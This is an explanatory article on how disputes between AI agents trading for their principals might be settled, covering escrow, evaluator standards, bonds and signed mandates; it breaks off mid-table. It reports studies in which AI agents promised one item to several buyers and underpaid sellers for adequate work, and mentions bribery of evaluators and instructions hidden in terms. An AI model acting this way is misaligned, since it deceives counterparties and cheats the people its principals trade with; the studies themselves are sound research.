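# Human arbiters in disputes between autonomous AI agents

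## What is a dispute between AI agents, and who are the parties to it?

An AI agent is software that acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, without the principal approving each step. It might search, bargain or pay. When the agents of two principals strike a deal and the deal goes wrong, an arbiter has to rule on who keeps the money. The arbiter may be a person, a panel, a program or another AI model. As in any sale, it has to decide whether the goods arrived, whether they were any good, and what the two sides had promised. The conditions are newer, because the bargaining can take seconds, the sums can be tiny, and possibly no human read the terms before the payment went through.

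Agents have already traded real goods this way. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 employees of one AI company let agents buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025. An AI model first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. The agents then posted listings, negotiated and closed deals in a chat channel without asking their humans for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the humans then met to hand over the goods. Because the participants were colleagues and buyers could inspect the goods before taking them home, the experiment left out much of what causes disputes over sales between strangers.

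### One deal, from search to delivery

Disputes are more likely in a deal between strangers, as in this invented example. A small consultancy that studies restaurant hygiene tells its agent to buy data. The agent searches the listings, finds a seller's agent offering tidied public inspection records, and bargains the price down to $40. The two agents agree on a one-line description, "cleaned dataset, all usable columns kept". The buyer's agent pays and the seller's agent sends the file, but the column with the inspectors' written comments is missing. The buyer's agent objects that comments are usable, so the description required the seller to keep them. The seller's agent replies that the same description allowed it to remove the column, because half the entries were blank and cleaning a dataset means removing columns like that.

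This dispute began in the negotiation, with wording too vague to establish what the file should contain. It could just as easily have begun at another stage. A seller's agent may list data it does not have, or promise an exclusive copy to two buyers. A buyer's agent may pay more than its principal allowed, or confirm receipt before anything arrives.

In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often agents make such mistakes. They built three simulated second-hand markets of 100 agents each, ran them for 30 simulated days, and then put five AI models in turn in charge of 20 of the agents for another week. The ordinary instructions told agents to list only what they owned and to describe it truthfully, but all five models still tried to promise one item to several buyers. One seller with a single tablet committed it twice. Of 916 deals in which a tested agent was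 the seller, the platform recorded 141 (15.4%) as completed although the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller had stated. "Completed" meant only that both agents had confirmed the deal. Some of this comes from the simulator's design, since the platform did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, as a real marketplace could. The simulation also had no human buyers opening parcels and no complaints procedure, so 15.4% is a rate of faulty deals and is little guide to how many people would have complained.

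Engineers have built much more to handle payments by AI agents than to handle the disputes that may follow. Legal Context Protocol's *The Problem*, which promotes a proposed legal standard for such deals, counted over twenty protocols for agent commerce as of March 2026. Some handle payment, and others handle checkout, the agent's identity or its spending limits. According to *The Problem*, none of them settles which terms applied or what happens when a service fails. This claim calls for some caution because the proposed standard is meant to fill that gap, but *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026) is consistent with it. That paper says the Agentic Commerce Protocol covers the exchange at checkout, and the Agent Payments Protocol covers authorisation, authenticity and accountability for the payment.

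A common safeguard is escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the $40 until a stated condition is met. One such program is a smart contract, which runs on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) and holds and moves funds according to fixed rules. Xu (2026) gives the model case in *The Agent Economy*. One agent hires another for a computation and deposits the payment, the second submits a cryptographic proof that it has finished, and the smart contract verifies the proof and releases the payment. For events outside the blockchain, a smart contract needs an oracle, a mechanism that supplies data about them. Xu's example is a meter that records how much electricity an agent has consumed, but no meter measures whether a column of comments was usable.

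### Four kinds of dispute

Small changes to the dataset deal produce quite different disputes. If no file arrives, or an empty one, the dispute is about non-delivery, and a program can check it by looking for the file and counting its rows. Delivery of physical goods is harder to check, because the program depends on what carriers report and on rules that somebody wrote in advance. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) records a simulated escrow dispute over a parcel that the carrier had taken to the wrong address. The AI agent running the escrow noticed that the buyer's and seller's tracking numbers did not match, and its policy barred payment to the seller in that case. The agent also read the policy as allowing a refund only if the postcode on the seller's parcel differed from the one on the order, and the postcodes were the same. So although it had the right facts, it paid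 nobody and held the money, which the paper counts as a failure.

If the file instead arrives with every column in place, but with some restaurants listed twice and a few dates in the wrong format, the seller may call it clean and the buyer may disagree. This is a quality dispute, and someone has to judge whether the file is clean enough. The parties could have made much of this checkable by agreeing on a number beforehand, such as under 1% duplicate rows. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends a similar approach. If a result would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the party handing out the work should keep splitting the task until each piece fits a precise test. This works for duplicate rows, but it is harder to see how a logo or a translation could be split this way. The paper also concedes that for short, low-stakes tasks the overhead of such arrangements may exceed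 the value of the work, and a $40 dataset is probably close to that point.

In the deal as first described, the dispute is about meaning. Both agents have the same file and description, and they agree that the comments are missing. They disagree about what "cleaned" and "usable" meant, and inspecting the file more closely won't settle that. Sometimes a dispute involves two conflicting texts. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but the policy on the webpage it linked to did not allow claims after travel. One issue in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, was whether the customer should have checked the chatbot's answer against the webpage, and the tribunal member thought not.

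In the last case, the file is perfect, but the consultancy that bought it says it had told its agent to spend no more than $25. The seller has done nothing wrong and may have had no way of knowing about the limit. This dispute is about the agent's authority, so the evidence is in the principal's instructions, ideally in a signed record of them (a mandate), rather than in the file. Instructions tend to be less specific than the choices an agent makes under them. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) observes that someone who tells an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000 has approved a budget and little else. The customer's bank may see what the agent spent without seeing what the customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

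An unwanted purchase is a different case. One agent in Anthropic's market bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Because he had given the agent a budget and let it choose, he seems to have had no complaint against the seller.

A single complaint may raise all of these issues. The consultancy could say that the comments are missing, that the rest is full of duplicates and that its agent should never have paid $40. It helps to separate these points because a program can count duplicates while a person considers what "usable" means. Answering one question can also make the others moot. For example, if the purchase doesn't bind the consultancy, nobody needs to interpret the description.

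### Who can sue whom

On screen the dispute has two parties, the agent that paid and the agent that delivered. Neither of them stands to gain or lose the $40. The consultancy does, and so does whoever owns the seller's agent. Kotecha (2025), in *Agentic Dispute Protocol*, a draft standard for complaints that agents file themselves, writes this into the form: a claim names each agent together with the organisation behind it. (The draft expired in April 2026.)

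Xu gives more weight to the agents' own lack of legal standing. Xu argues that courts fail here because agents cannot be sued or made to testify and face no real consequence for breach beyond termination, so the smart contract has to serve as the judge. Similar ideas appear in agents' own posts. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network on which only AI agents post, reproduces a February 2026 post titled "When Agents Need to Sue Each Other". The post presents escrow, plus a network of neutral third parties who stake collateral, as a complete legal system for agents.

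Nobody can sue an agent, but a cheated buyer can sue the human behind it, or that human's company. Xu acknowledges that every action of today's agents ultimately depends on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys, so the conclusion about courts does not follow. In the bereavement case, Air Canada suggested, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02.

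That case offers only limited support because it is not a court decision, as Business Law Today notes, and it concerned a company's chatbot misinforming a person, with no second agent involved. Still, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expects courts to treat agents the same way, as instruments of whoever deployed them. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* points out that courts can do this without first deciding whether a machine is conscious or a legal person.

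Xu's objection still has some force, because the right human can be hard to reach. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) imagines a founder who runs a company with AI agents in place of staff, and warns that holding the founder liable for what they do could be hard. The buyer also has to find the principal. The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* lists the questions every such deal should answer, and the first is "who is ultimately behind an action?" According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, by Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Xu would also like to see agents that create their own identities and hold their own wallets with no human sponsor, in which case there really would be no person to enforce a judgment against.

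A more ordinary obstacle to suing over the $40 dataset is the expense. The Air Canada passenger won C$650.88 in damages, and the proceedings cost C$125 in fees, which the airline had to reimburse. The ruling came fifteen months after the flights. The fees alone would exceed the price of the dataset, and few people would wait fifteen months for $40 even if they were sure of winning. Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, and the law professor David Hoffman still expect courts to hear agents' disputes, using doctrines that judges developed for people. They predict in a paper, summarised in the association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, that the outcomes will be costly, fragmented and unpredictable. The association's own business is resolving disputes outside court. Small losses can also add up to a case worth bringing. On the Consumer Finance Monitor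 podcast in 2026, McCormack and Hoffman discussed how one error, repeated over thousands or millions of automated deals, could produce a class action.

Some cheaper procedures fall between the program and the court. In mediation, a neutral person helps the parties reach their own settlement but cannot impose one; a mediator might help the consultancy get $10 back. Arbitration is a private procedure that both parties have agreed to and whose award courts will enforce, so an arbitrator could make a binding ruling on what "usable" meant. Kotecha's draft also provides for expert determination, in which an expert establishes the facts and applies a formula that the parties set earlier. Online dispute resolution (ODR) means handling disputes through software, whether by negotiation, mediation or decision.

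### What a human might do

A human judge in these disputes could do several different jobs. The most obvious is to decide every case, which means opening the file, reading the line about usable columns, and making a ruling. The human can also share the decision with a panel. The sample award in Kotecha's draft comes from two AI judges and one human, so the human would hear every case without deciding any of them alone.

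A human may instead hear only appeals. A program or an AI model rules on the comments column, and a person reviews the ruling if the loser objects. Escalation means moving a case from a cheaper arbiter to a more expensive one under a stated rule. The details of the rule matter. For example, if an appeal costs $50 and the winner cannot recover the fee, the right to a human hearing is worth nothing to someone who has lost $40.

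The human may instead set the rules and audit the results, without ever hearing of this file. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) advises the people who write contracts and platform terms to name arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods in advance for high-value commitments. It warns that contesting or unwinding a deal this way happens only at human speed. For auditing, Kotecha asks dispute services to test human and AI judges regularly for bias and publish the results. Rule-setting can also change what kind of dispute reaches the arbiter. If the marketplace's human managers had required sellers to list every column they remove, the dispute over "usable" would have narrowed to whether the seller's agent had listed the comments column, which a program can look up.

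## How does escrow settle who gets paid?

The simplest rule lets the buyer decide. The consultancy's agent opens the dataset and pays what it thinks the file is worth. This is quick and needs no third party, but the agent saves money by finding fault with the work.

In *When Agent Markets Arrive*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) tested a rule close to this one in Diagon, a simulated market of 25 agents from five families of AI models. In each round every agent received two tasks, such as querying a database or writing code, and had to hire another agent to do them. Sellers submitted sealed bids with a price and a short description of their approach. The buyer picked a winner, inspected the finished work and chose what share of the bid to pay, from a guaranteed minimum of 50% up to 100%. Nobody reviewed this decision. The share paid went onto both agents' records, where future trading partners could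 see it.

Diagon counts a deal as disputed if the buyer paid less than 95% of the bid, which happened in about 42% of deals. Most deductions had some basis, because more than a third of the work completely failed the tasks' own tests. Buyers kept whatever they withheld, yet they paid an average of 59% of the bid for complete failures and 98% for work that passed every test.

The false-dispute rate is the share of adequate work, meaning work that scored at least half marks, for which the buyer deducted payment. It was 14% across 1,161 pieces of work. This probably overstates how often buyers cheated, since a buyer can reasonably pay less for work that is half right. For work that scored 90% or more, the rate was 5%. Buyers disputed work with mid-range scores most often, in 41% to 65% of deals, and the $40 file with one missing column would probably fall in that range. Buyer agents built on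 the GLM family of models underpaid for 16.7% of adequate work, compared with 2.0% for those built on GPT.

The guaranteed half limits what a seller can lose to an unfair buyer, but it also goes to sellers who fail to do the work. Under Diagon's rule, a seller who sent the consultancy an empty file would keep $20.

Liu and colleagues did not test other settlement rules, so Diagon doesn't show whether a smaller guarantee or an independent judge would have worked better. They varied the agents' instructions, whether agents could see one another's model family, and how quickly the market replaced its poorest members. Telling agents to be honest did not reliably reduce disputes, and in one run it increased them, which the researchers attributed to honest buyers marking down poor work. False disputes did not become rarer over time despite the public records, possibly because the records show the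 same low number for a seller who did bad work and a seller whose buyer cheated.

### Letting agents choose a mediator

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) did compare different rules, in a simpler market. Eighteen agents, all running the same AI model, bartered three goods for 200 rounds. An agent that received an offer could accept it, refuse it, or take the other agent's goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen also added agents programmed always to cheat, four at first and eventually sixteen.

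In one version of the market, the agents proposed designs for a neutral mediator and voted on which to adopt. For each trade, each side then chose whether to use the mediator, at no charge. If both did, the mediator carried out the trade and neither could cheat. The agents sent 57.8% of trades through it, and honest agents were 29% better off than in a market where agents could only send messages.

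This mediator is closer to escrow than to ordinary mediation because it doesn't help anyone reach a compromise. Its task was also easy because units of a good were interchangeable. With the dataset, it could ensure that the file and the $40 changed hands together, but the two sides would still disagree about the comments column.

Another version had a complaints court. Filing a complaint carried a fee of 1 unit of utility (the simulation's measure of benefit). The agent received 3 units if it won and lost another 2 if the complaint was invalid. Honest agents ended up about 30% worse off than with messages alone. Ng and Shen say the fee and the penalty discouraged victims from complaining, but an unused court should leave agents about as well off as no court. The court version was also well behind in the first 50 rounds, before the programmed cheats arrived. Chance may explain part of the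 gap, because the researchers ran each version only once.

### Giving the decision to an evaluator

Escrow can also take the decision away from the buyer. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026) propose a standard for this in *ERC-8183*, using smart contracts on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Their draft has three roles: a client who pays, a provider who does the work, and an evaluator who alone may accept or reject the work after the provider submits it. The client names the evaluator when creating the job. The evaluator is a blockchain address, which could belong to a person, a company's software, or another smart contract that counts a panel's votes. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce, that the standard is still a draft with limited use.

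A job under the draft is always in one of six states:

| State | Who can move the job, and how | Who has the money |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The client can pay the agreed price into escrow or cancel | Client |
| Funded | The provider can submit work; the evaluator can reject the job early; after the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund | Escrow |
| Submitted | Only the evaluator can accept or reject; after the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund | Escrow |
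| Completed | Nobody | Provider, minus any fees |
| Rejected | Nobody | Client |
| Expired | Nobody | Client |

Suppose the consultancy's agent creates a job on Monday. It enters the description ("cleaned dataset, all usable columns kept"), names an evaluator and sets a deadline of noon on Friday. The two agents agree on $40, and the buyer's agent pays it into escrow. The buyer then cannot take the money back on its own, which protects the seller once it has started work. On Wednesday the seller's agent submits a hash, a short code computed from the file. Altering the file would produce a different hash. The file stays off the blockchain.

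The evaluator opens the file and sees that the comments are missing. It can accept the work, which sends the seller $40 minus any fees, or reject it, which returns the money to the buyer. The core standard has no way to give the seller $30 and the buyer $10, although that might be the fairest result for a file with one column missing. The contract also doesn't control the file, so a buyer who already has a copy can keep both it and the refund.

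If the evaluator never answers, the refund becomes available at noon on Friday, and anyone can trigger it. The seller then gets nothing, even if the file was perfect. In the draft's sample code, a late acceptance still counts if it arrives before anyone claims the refund, so the result could depend on who acts first. The draft also allows the buyer to name itself as evaluator. It can then get its money back by doing nothing, which leaves the seller worse off than in Diagon, where it would keep half.

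The operator of a service that rates agents raised this problem in the forum discussion of *ERC-8183* and suggested a partial fix. The evaluator would post its verdict to a separate smart contract, and anyone could then trigger the payment or refund. The evaluator would no longer have to be online at settlement but would still have to reach a verdict before the deadline.

There is no appeal. Crapis and colleagues write in the draft's security considerations: "No dispute resolution or arbitration; reject/expire is final." The seller could still sue the consultancy, but that would cost far more than $40.

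Developers encountered this finality in April 2026, during a trial reported in the discussion of *ERC-8183* and run on a test network where the money has no real value. The evaluator's software failed to read the seller's address and rejected the job as a precaution. The operator fixed the fault, but the contract did not allow a second ruling. The corrected software would have rejected the job anyway, because it gave the seller a grade of D based on the transaction history of the seller's blockchain account, not on the quality of the work. In a later trial reported in the same discussion, the seller got the same grade, but the evaluator accepted the job on the grounds that there was too little history to judge. A right of appeal would have helped with the software fault, but it would have done less about a test that measured the wrong thing, unless the appeal judge looked at the work itself.

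In the discussion of *ERC-8183*, some participants wanted rejection to be less final. One argued that a provider might need to make only a small revision, or that the client might want to offer the same job to someone else. A defender of the draft replied that providers can get feedback and revise before they submit, and that submitting commits them to a final version. This works if the buyer looks at a draft of the file. But in the dataset deal, the seller's agent left out the comments because it thought it was supposed to, so it may have seen no reason to ask for feedback. It could probably restore the column in seconds, but the two agents would have to open a new job to pay for it.

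### Dishonest evaluators

An evaluator with this much power is worth corrupting, and Mao and colleagues describe several ways to do it. A seller might bribe the evaluator to accept bad work, or one person might secretly run both the seller and the evaluator. If a marketplace picks evaluators from a pool, an attacker could fill the pool with duplicates that look like separate evaluators, or rig the assignment so that a chosen evaluator gets the job. These attacks can also favour the buyer, who could bribe an evaluator to reject good work and then keep both the file and the money.

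An evaluator can also be biased without being corrupt. In the draft's sample code, the evaluator collects its fee only when it accepts the work. One developer in the discussion of *ERC-8183* pointed out that this rewards evaluators for accepting everything, and proposed paying them for rejections too, with no fee if the job expires. This change would also give them a reason to decide on time.

Under that proposal, the total fee would be 0.5% of the price, and the evaluator would receive 80% of it. For the $40 dataset, that is 16 cents, which pays for about 38 seconds of a person's time at $15 an hour. A program could count duplicate rows for 16 cents, and an AI model might read the whole file, but a human evaluator would need a much higher percentage or a much more expensive job.

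A common safeguard against corruption is to use several reviewers. A developer posting as Trishir in the discussion of *ERC-8183* proposed a panel of three who would compare the request, the agent's program and its output, with two votes deciding the case. Suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of being corrupt. If the three are independent, at least two will be corrupt only about 3% of the time. But if one person secretly holds two of the seats, the risk returns to 10%, the same as with a single reviewer, even though the buyer and seller have paid for three reviews.

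Picking the panel at random makes it harder to bribe evaluators in advance, but the protection depends on who is in the pool. An attacker who controls 30% of a large pool would have a majority on about 22% of three-person panels. The marketplace therefore needs a way to check that evaluators are separate people or organisations, which blockchain addresses alone can't show.

Evaluators could also put up a performance bond, money they lose if they misbehave. A seller facing rejection would pay a bribe of up to $40 to save a $40 sale. If inspectors catch one corrupt ruling in ten, the bond has to be above $400 for an evaluator who takes a $40 bribe to lose money on average. Evaluators could use one bond for many jobs, but then they could take several bribes before anyone caught them. Someone would also have to decide whether a disputed ruling was corrupt or just mistaken, and honest evaluators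 may avoid unclear cases if a mistake could cost them $400.

Trishir's proposal requires sellers to post a bond as well. A seller's agent would deposit money before starting work, and the client would receive it as compensation if the agent failed. Without such a bond, a seller under *ERC-8183* risks only its payment and the cost of its work.

Reputation is cheaper because nobody has to lock up money. Trishir would calculate it from completed payments, forfeited bonds and dispute results, since ratings are easy to fake. Mao and colleagues warn that agents can also inflate a transaction record by trading with themselves, and that new agents have no record at all. Trishir estimates that a full job costs $10 to $30 in network fees on Ethereum's main network, but only 1 to 5 cents on the cheaper networks built on top of it. Someone who ran the client, the provider and the evaluator could therefore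 build a record of 100 successful jobs on those networks for $1 to $5, plus any platform fees. Counting only deals with established, unrelated buyers would make reputation harder to fake, but even harder for newcomers to earn.

### Paying unless somebody objects

An evaluator under *ERC-8183* has to rule on every delivery before the seller gets paid, including deliveries that nobody would have complained about. One participant in the discussion of *ERC-8183* thought payment should be the default instead, because challenges should be rare in a healthy economy. Under this approach, called optimistic settlement, the system treats a claim as true unless someone challenges it within a set time.

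The delegation framework that recommends splitting work into testable pieces also proposes optimistic escrow, for work that is hard to test. It would operate as follows:

1. The buyer's payment goes into escrow, and the seller adds a bond before starting work.
2. The seller delivers, and a fixed period for objections begins.
3. If nobody objects, the escrow pays the seller and returns the bond.
4. To object, the buyer has to put up a matching bond.
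5. A program tries to settle the dispute, for example by running an agreed test.
6. If that fails, the case goes to a panel of human experts or AI agents, and the smart contract moves the money according to their ruling.

Blockchain services such as UMA's optimistic oracle and Kleros already send contested questions to paid human voters.

Optimistic escrow pays the seller if nobody acts, whereas *ERC-8183* refunds the buyer. The buyer's agent therefore has to check the file before the period ends. It could notice a missing column within seconds, but the consultancy might take months to discover that some of the inspection dates are wrong. An error found after the deadline would lower the seller's reputation, but the escrow would not refund the buyer.

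The scheme only works if buyers object to bad work, so it matters whether objecting is worth their while. Let V be the sum in dispute, B the buyer's bond, c the cost of bringing the challenge (such as fees and time spent on evidence) and p the buyer's chance of winning. A buyer who wins recovers V and gets the bond back. A buyer who loses forfeits B. The cost c is gone either way. On average, a challenge pays if:

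pV − (1 − p)B − c > 0

This rearranges to p > (B + c) / (V + B). For the dataset, suppose V is $40, B is $10 and c is $5. The threshold is then 15/50, so the consultancy should challenge if it thinks its chance of winning is above 30%. If the winner also received the other side's $10 bond, the threshold would fall to 25%.

The result changes if less money is at stake. Suppose the panel can award partial refunds, and the missing comments are worth only $10. The consultancy would then need a more than 75% chance of winning for the dispute to be worthwhile, which is high when the disagreement is over the meaning of "usable". Partial refunds make rulings fairer, but they can also make small defects not worth disputing.

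For a 30-cent purchase, the same bond and costs make a challenge pointless. Even a buyer who is certain to win would lose $4.70 by spending $5 to recover 30 cents. Removing the bond doesn't help, because the cost alone exceeds the 30 cents at stake. To bring the threshold back to 30%, the bond would have to fall to 7.5 cents and the cost to 3.75 cents, and only an automated process could be that cheap. Unless someone else paid for the human panel, a seller could send 30-cent buyers something worthless with little risk of a challenge.

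Buyers could get around this by combining claims. If a hundred buyers lost 30 cents each to the same fault, and one ruling could cover all of them, V would be $30. With a $10 bond and $5 in costs, the threshold would be 37.5%. Someone would still have to find the other buyers and show that their cases were the same.

The seller's bond affects whether cheating pays. Suppose it costs the seller $20 to clean the data properly and nothing to send an empty file, and honest work earns a $20 profit. With no bond, sending the empty file pays better unless the seller has at least a 50% chance of losing a challenge. A $10 bond lowers that threshold to 40%, and a $40 bond lowers it to 25%. This calculation leaves out reputation, but a modest bond probably won't deter much cheating if buyers rarely check what they receive.

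Bonds on buyers mainly deter nuisance claims. An AI agent can write a complaint for almost nothing, so c may be close to zero. Without a bond, even a claim with a 10% chance of success would be worth $4 on average, and a buyer's agent that only maximized profit would challenge every delivery. With a bond of more than about $4.50, such a claim would lose money on average, and with the $10 bond it would lose $5.

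Caution can also deter good claims. Ng and Shen's complaints court fits the same formula, with V at 3, B at 2 and c at 1, if we assume that winners did not get the filing fee back. An agent could then expect to gain from complaining if its chance of winning was above 60%. The judge decided cases by checking a public record of trades, so genuine victims should have been close to certain of winning and could expect to gain about 2 units per complaint. If the fee and the penalty deterred them from complaining, as the researchers believe, the agents were more cautious than their expected gains justified.

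The bond that stops nuisance claims can also shut out people with little money. A buyer with a 90% chance of winning back $40 would gain $30 on average by challenging, but can't do so without $15 to spare. A buyer who has the $15 but needs it for something else might sensibly give up a claim with even odds, although it would be worth $10 on average. The problem grows with the price. If the bond stays at a quarter of the price, challenging a $4,000 purchase means locking up $1,000 until the panel rules. A wealthy seller could exploit this by cheating mostly the buyers who look least able to pay.

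The delegation framework describes a related danger, that safety could become a luxury, leaving poorer users with unverified or optimistic deals. It calls for a minimum level of reliability for everyone. For bonds, that could mean waiving them for buyers with a good record, or letting an insurer put up the money in return for a share of what the buyer wins. A waiver would do little for first-time buyers, who have no record, and an insurer would probably turn down the 30-cent claims.

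## What record does a judge of an agents' deal need?

A buyer who puts up a bond still has to prove the complaint. In the dataset deal, the payment record would show that $40 moved from one account to another, but not that the seller promised "all usable columns", that the comments were missing, or that the consultancy had set a limit of $25.

*Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* (Fisher and McCormack, 2026) sets out what else a judge would need. David Fisher runs Integra Ledger, which supplies software for agent commerce, and McCormack headed the American Arbitration Association at the time, so both had an interest in better records. The association summarises their framework as four questions: who is behind an action, on whose behalf they are acting, what the parties agreed, and what authority the agent had.

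### Who is behind the action?

Payment records are more useful for this question than for the other three. A card payment leads back to a bank that has checked its customer's identity. But the bank holds that information, so a judge may have to ask for it.

A payment from a cryptocurrency wallet may not show who owns the wallet. As Fisher and McCormack point out, a blockchain can prove that a certain key signed a transaction, but not that the key belongs to the finance chief of a particular company. A buyer could therefore prove the whole complaint and still have no one to collect from. This matters less while the $40 is still in escrow, because the escrow can refund the buyer even if the seller is never identified.

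### On whose behalf did the agent act?

The person who set up the agent may not be the party to the deal. An employee of the consultancy could have bought the dataset for the firm, or for a private project using the firm's card. The payment looks the same in both cases, so a judge needs evidence that the company exists and that this person had authority to act for it, such as a registration record and a signed authorisation.

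Fisher and McCormack think the chain of trust breaks most often at this point. They cite business email compromise, a fraud that exploits the gap between a person's identity and their authority in a company. It causes over $2.9 billion a year in reported losses in the United States. A cheap safeguard is to publish the agent's key in the company's internet domain records. This links the agent to whoever controls the domain but doesn't prove that the company approved a purchase.

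It may also be unclear which organisation is behind an agent's deal. One company may have built the agent, another deployed it, and a customer configured it. Which of them the deal binds is a legal question, but the record should at least identify all three.

### What did the agents agree?

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) produces signed evidence of what an agent bought. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the seller signs the checkout, which lists the items and the price. The buyer's side then signs a Checkout Mandate containing a hash of that checkout, so neither side can later substitute a different item or price. A separate Payment Mandate contains the same hash and authorises payment only for that checkout. The seller and the payment processor each return a receipt.

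In a dispute, a program recomputes the hash and checks that each receipt matches its mandate. If everything matches, a judge can rely on the documents as evidence of what the buyer and the companies saw. AP2 does not specify how a dispute should proceed, how long anyone must keep the documents, or how a judge obtains them. The buyer's bank might have the Payment Mandate but not the Checkout Mandate, which only the shopping agent and the seller are sure to have handled.

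The signed checkout for the dataset would prove the $40 price and whatever description the seller included. If that description was just "restaurant inspection data", the promise about usable columns would appear only in the agents' messages.

AP2 may still change. In April 2026, Google contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. A working group will evaluate it and develop it further, according to the alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* (2026).

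The Legal Context Protocol, which the American Arbitration Association and Integra Ledger launched in June 2026, covers the terms of the deal. A seller publishes a small file at a standard address on its website. The only thing the file must contain, according to Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, is a link to the seller's terms. Sellers can add more at four levels:

| Level | What the seller provides | What a judge can establish |
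|---|---|---|
| 1 | A link to the terms | Where the terms were, though the seller may have changed them since |
| 2 | A hash of the terms | The exact wording on offer |
| 3 | A requirement that buyers sign | That the buyer's key accepted this wording, and when |
| 4 | A dispute procedure, jurisdiction and contacts | Where to take the complaint, and under which law |

From level 2 up, the hash goes into the payment record and each side keeps its own copy of the terms. If the copies differ, the judge can hash both and see which one matches the recorded hash. Somebody must still have the file, because nobody can turn a hash back into the text.

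This would settle an argument over which version of the terms applied. It would help the consultancy less, because both its copy and the seller's contain the word "usable". The one-line description would also have to be in the hashed terms or the signed details of the deal, because a hash of the seller's standard terms alone would not cover it.

The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* lists Google, IBM, Circle, UiPath and Wayfair among the protocol's founding contributors, along with several blockchain networks. This launch statement reports no transactions or disputes that used the protocol, and a company can contribute to a standard without adopting it.

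Legal Context Protocol's *In Practice* illustrates its value with an invented case. A hospital network's agent orders an MRI scanner for $185,000, and the seller delivers a model worth $95,000. Without good records, the hospital would have to use a card chargeback, which is poorly suited to disputes over specifications, or sue a German company from the United States. With good records, an arbitrator orders the seller to deliver the right scanner or pay a refund and damages. The strongest evidence is the seller's signed checkout naming the model, the kind of document AP2 produces. The hash of the terms matters less because the dispute is over the model. A dispute over the word "usable" would have been a harder test.

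### What authority did the agent have?

A successful payment shows that the agent could spend the money, but not that its principal allowed the purchase. Some instructions make permission easy to check. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) gives the example of an agent told to buy two Bon Jovi tickets for next Saturday at up to $400 each. But an agent told to place someone's regular grocery order every Sunday has some discretion, the limits of which are open to argument. FBT Gibbons' *The Authority Problem* notes that a principal may dispute the merchant, item, price, timing, or a substitute that the agent chose.

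If the buyer is present, AP2 shows them the final checkout, and they sign it. If not, they sign an "open" mandate in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price. The agent must state its interpretation of the buyer's request, and the buyer must confirm it. The confirmation screen must run on ordinary code, not an AI model, because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase and sends the seller both mandates. The seller's software must check every condition and refuse the sale if any fails.

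Suppose the consultancy puts its $25 limit in the open mandate. The seller's software would compare that limit with the $40 price and reject the sale. If the seller went ahead anyway, the two mandates would prove the breach, and the seller could not claim it had no way of knowing about the limit.

But suppose the consultancy mentioned the $25 only in a chat with its agent, and the agent left it out of the mandate. If the consultancy missed the omission when the agent repeated the instructions back, and confirmed them, the signed record would support the seller. The chat might prove that the agent made a mistake, but the seller never saw the chat. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that mandates in general are strong evidence of the facts signed in them, but do not show that the purchase matched the person's request.

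An agent could also overspend by buying two $20 files from different sellers, each within the limit. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the seller rejected the previous attempt, but it relies on the agent to comply, and neither seller can see the other's sale. The company that supplies the payment credentials might notice if both purchases go through it. AP2 also does not cover one shopping agent passing its mandate to another, so a judge would have no standard record of that step.

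The Legal Context Protocol can add a human check before the agent commits. PYMNTS says the protocol halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off, while the American Arbitration Association says it does not slow or block deals. These descriptions are compatible because, according to the protocol's *Buyer Policy*, the buyer's own software stops the agent, under limits the buyer chooses. This guidance is advisory, so a buyer need not set any limits.

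In Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A*, for example, a company requires human approval for commitments above $10,000. When its agent proposes to commit $25,000 a year to a service, the software stops and a person reviews the terms before the agent signs. Other suggested triggers include a seller new to the buyer and an unfamiliar dispute service. Under those defaults, the $40 dataset would need approval just because the seller was new, which would remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

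The approval could also come from a supervisor agent, so "approved" in the record does not necessarily mean a human looked at the deal. The buyer's software checks structured fields, such as the price and jurisdiction, rather than the text of the terms. This protects it from instructions that a dishonest seller hides in the text, but it also means the software would miss a vague word like "usable".

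### Two drafts for handling the dispute

Once the parties have their evidence, they need a way to submit it and someone to rule on it. Kotecha's Agentic Dispute Protocol and Stone's Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (*ADRP*, 2026) are two proposals for this. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Neither is an adopted standard.

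| | Kotecha | Stone |
|---|---|---|
| Who files a complaint | Agents | Principals; an agent can only flag a problem |
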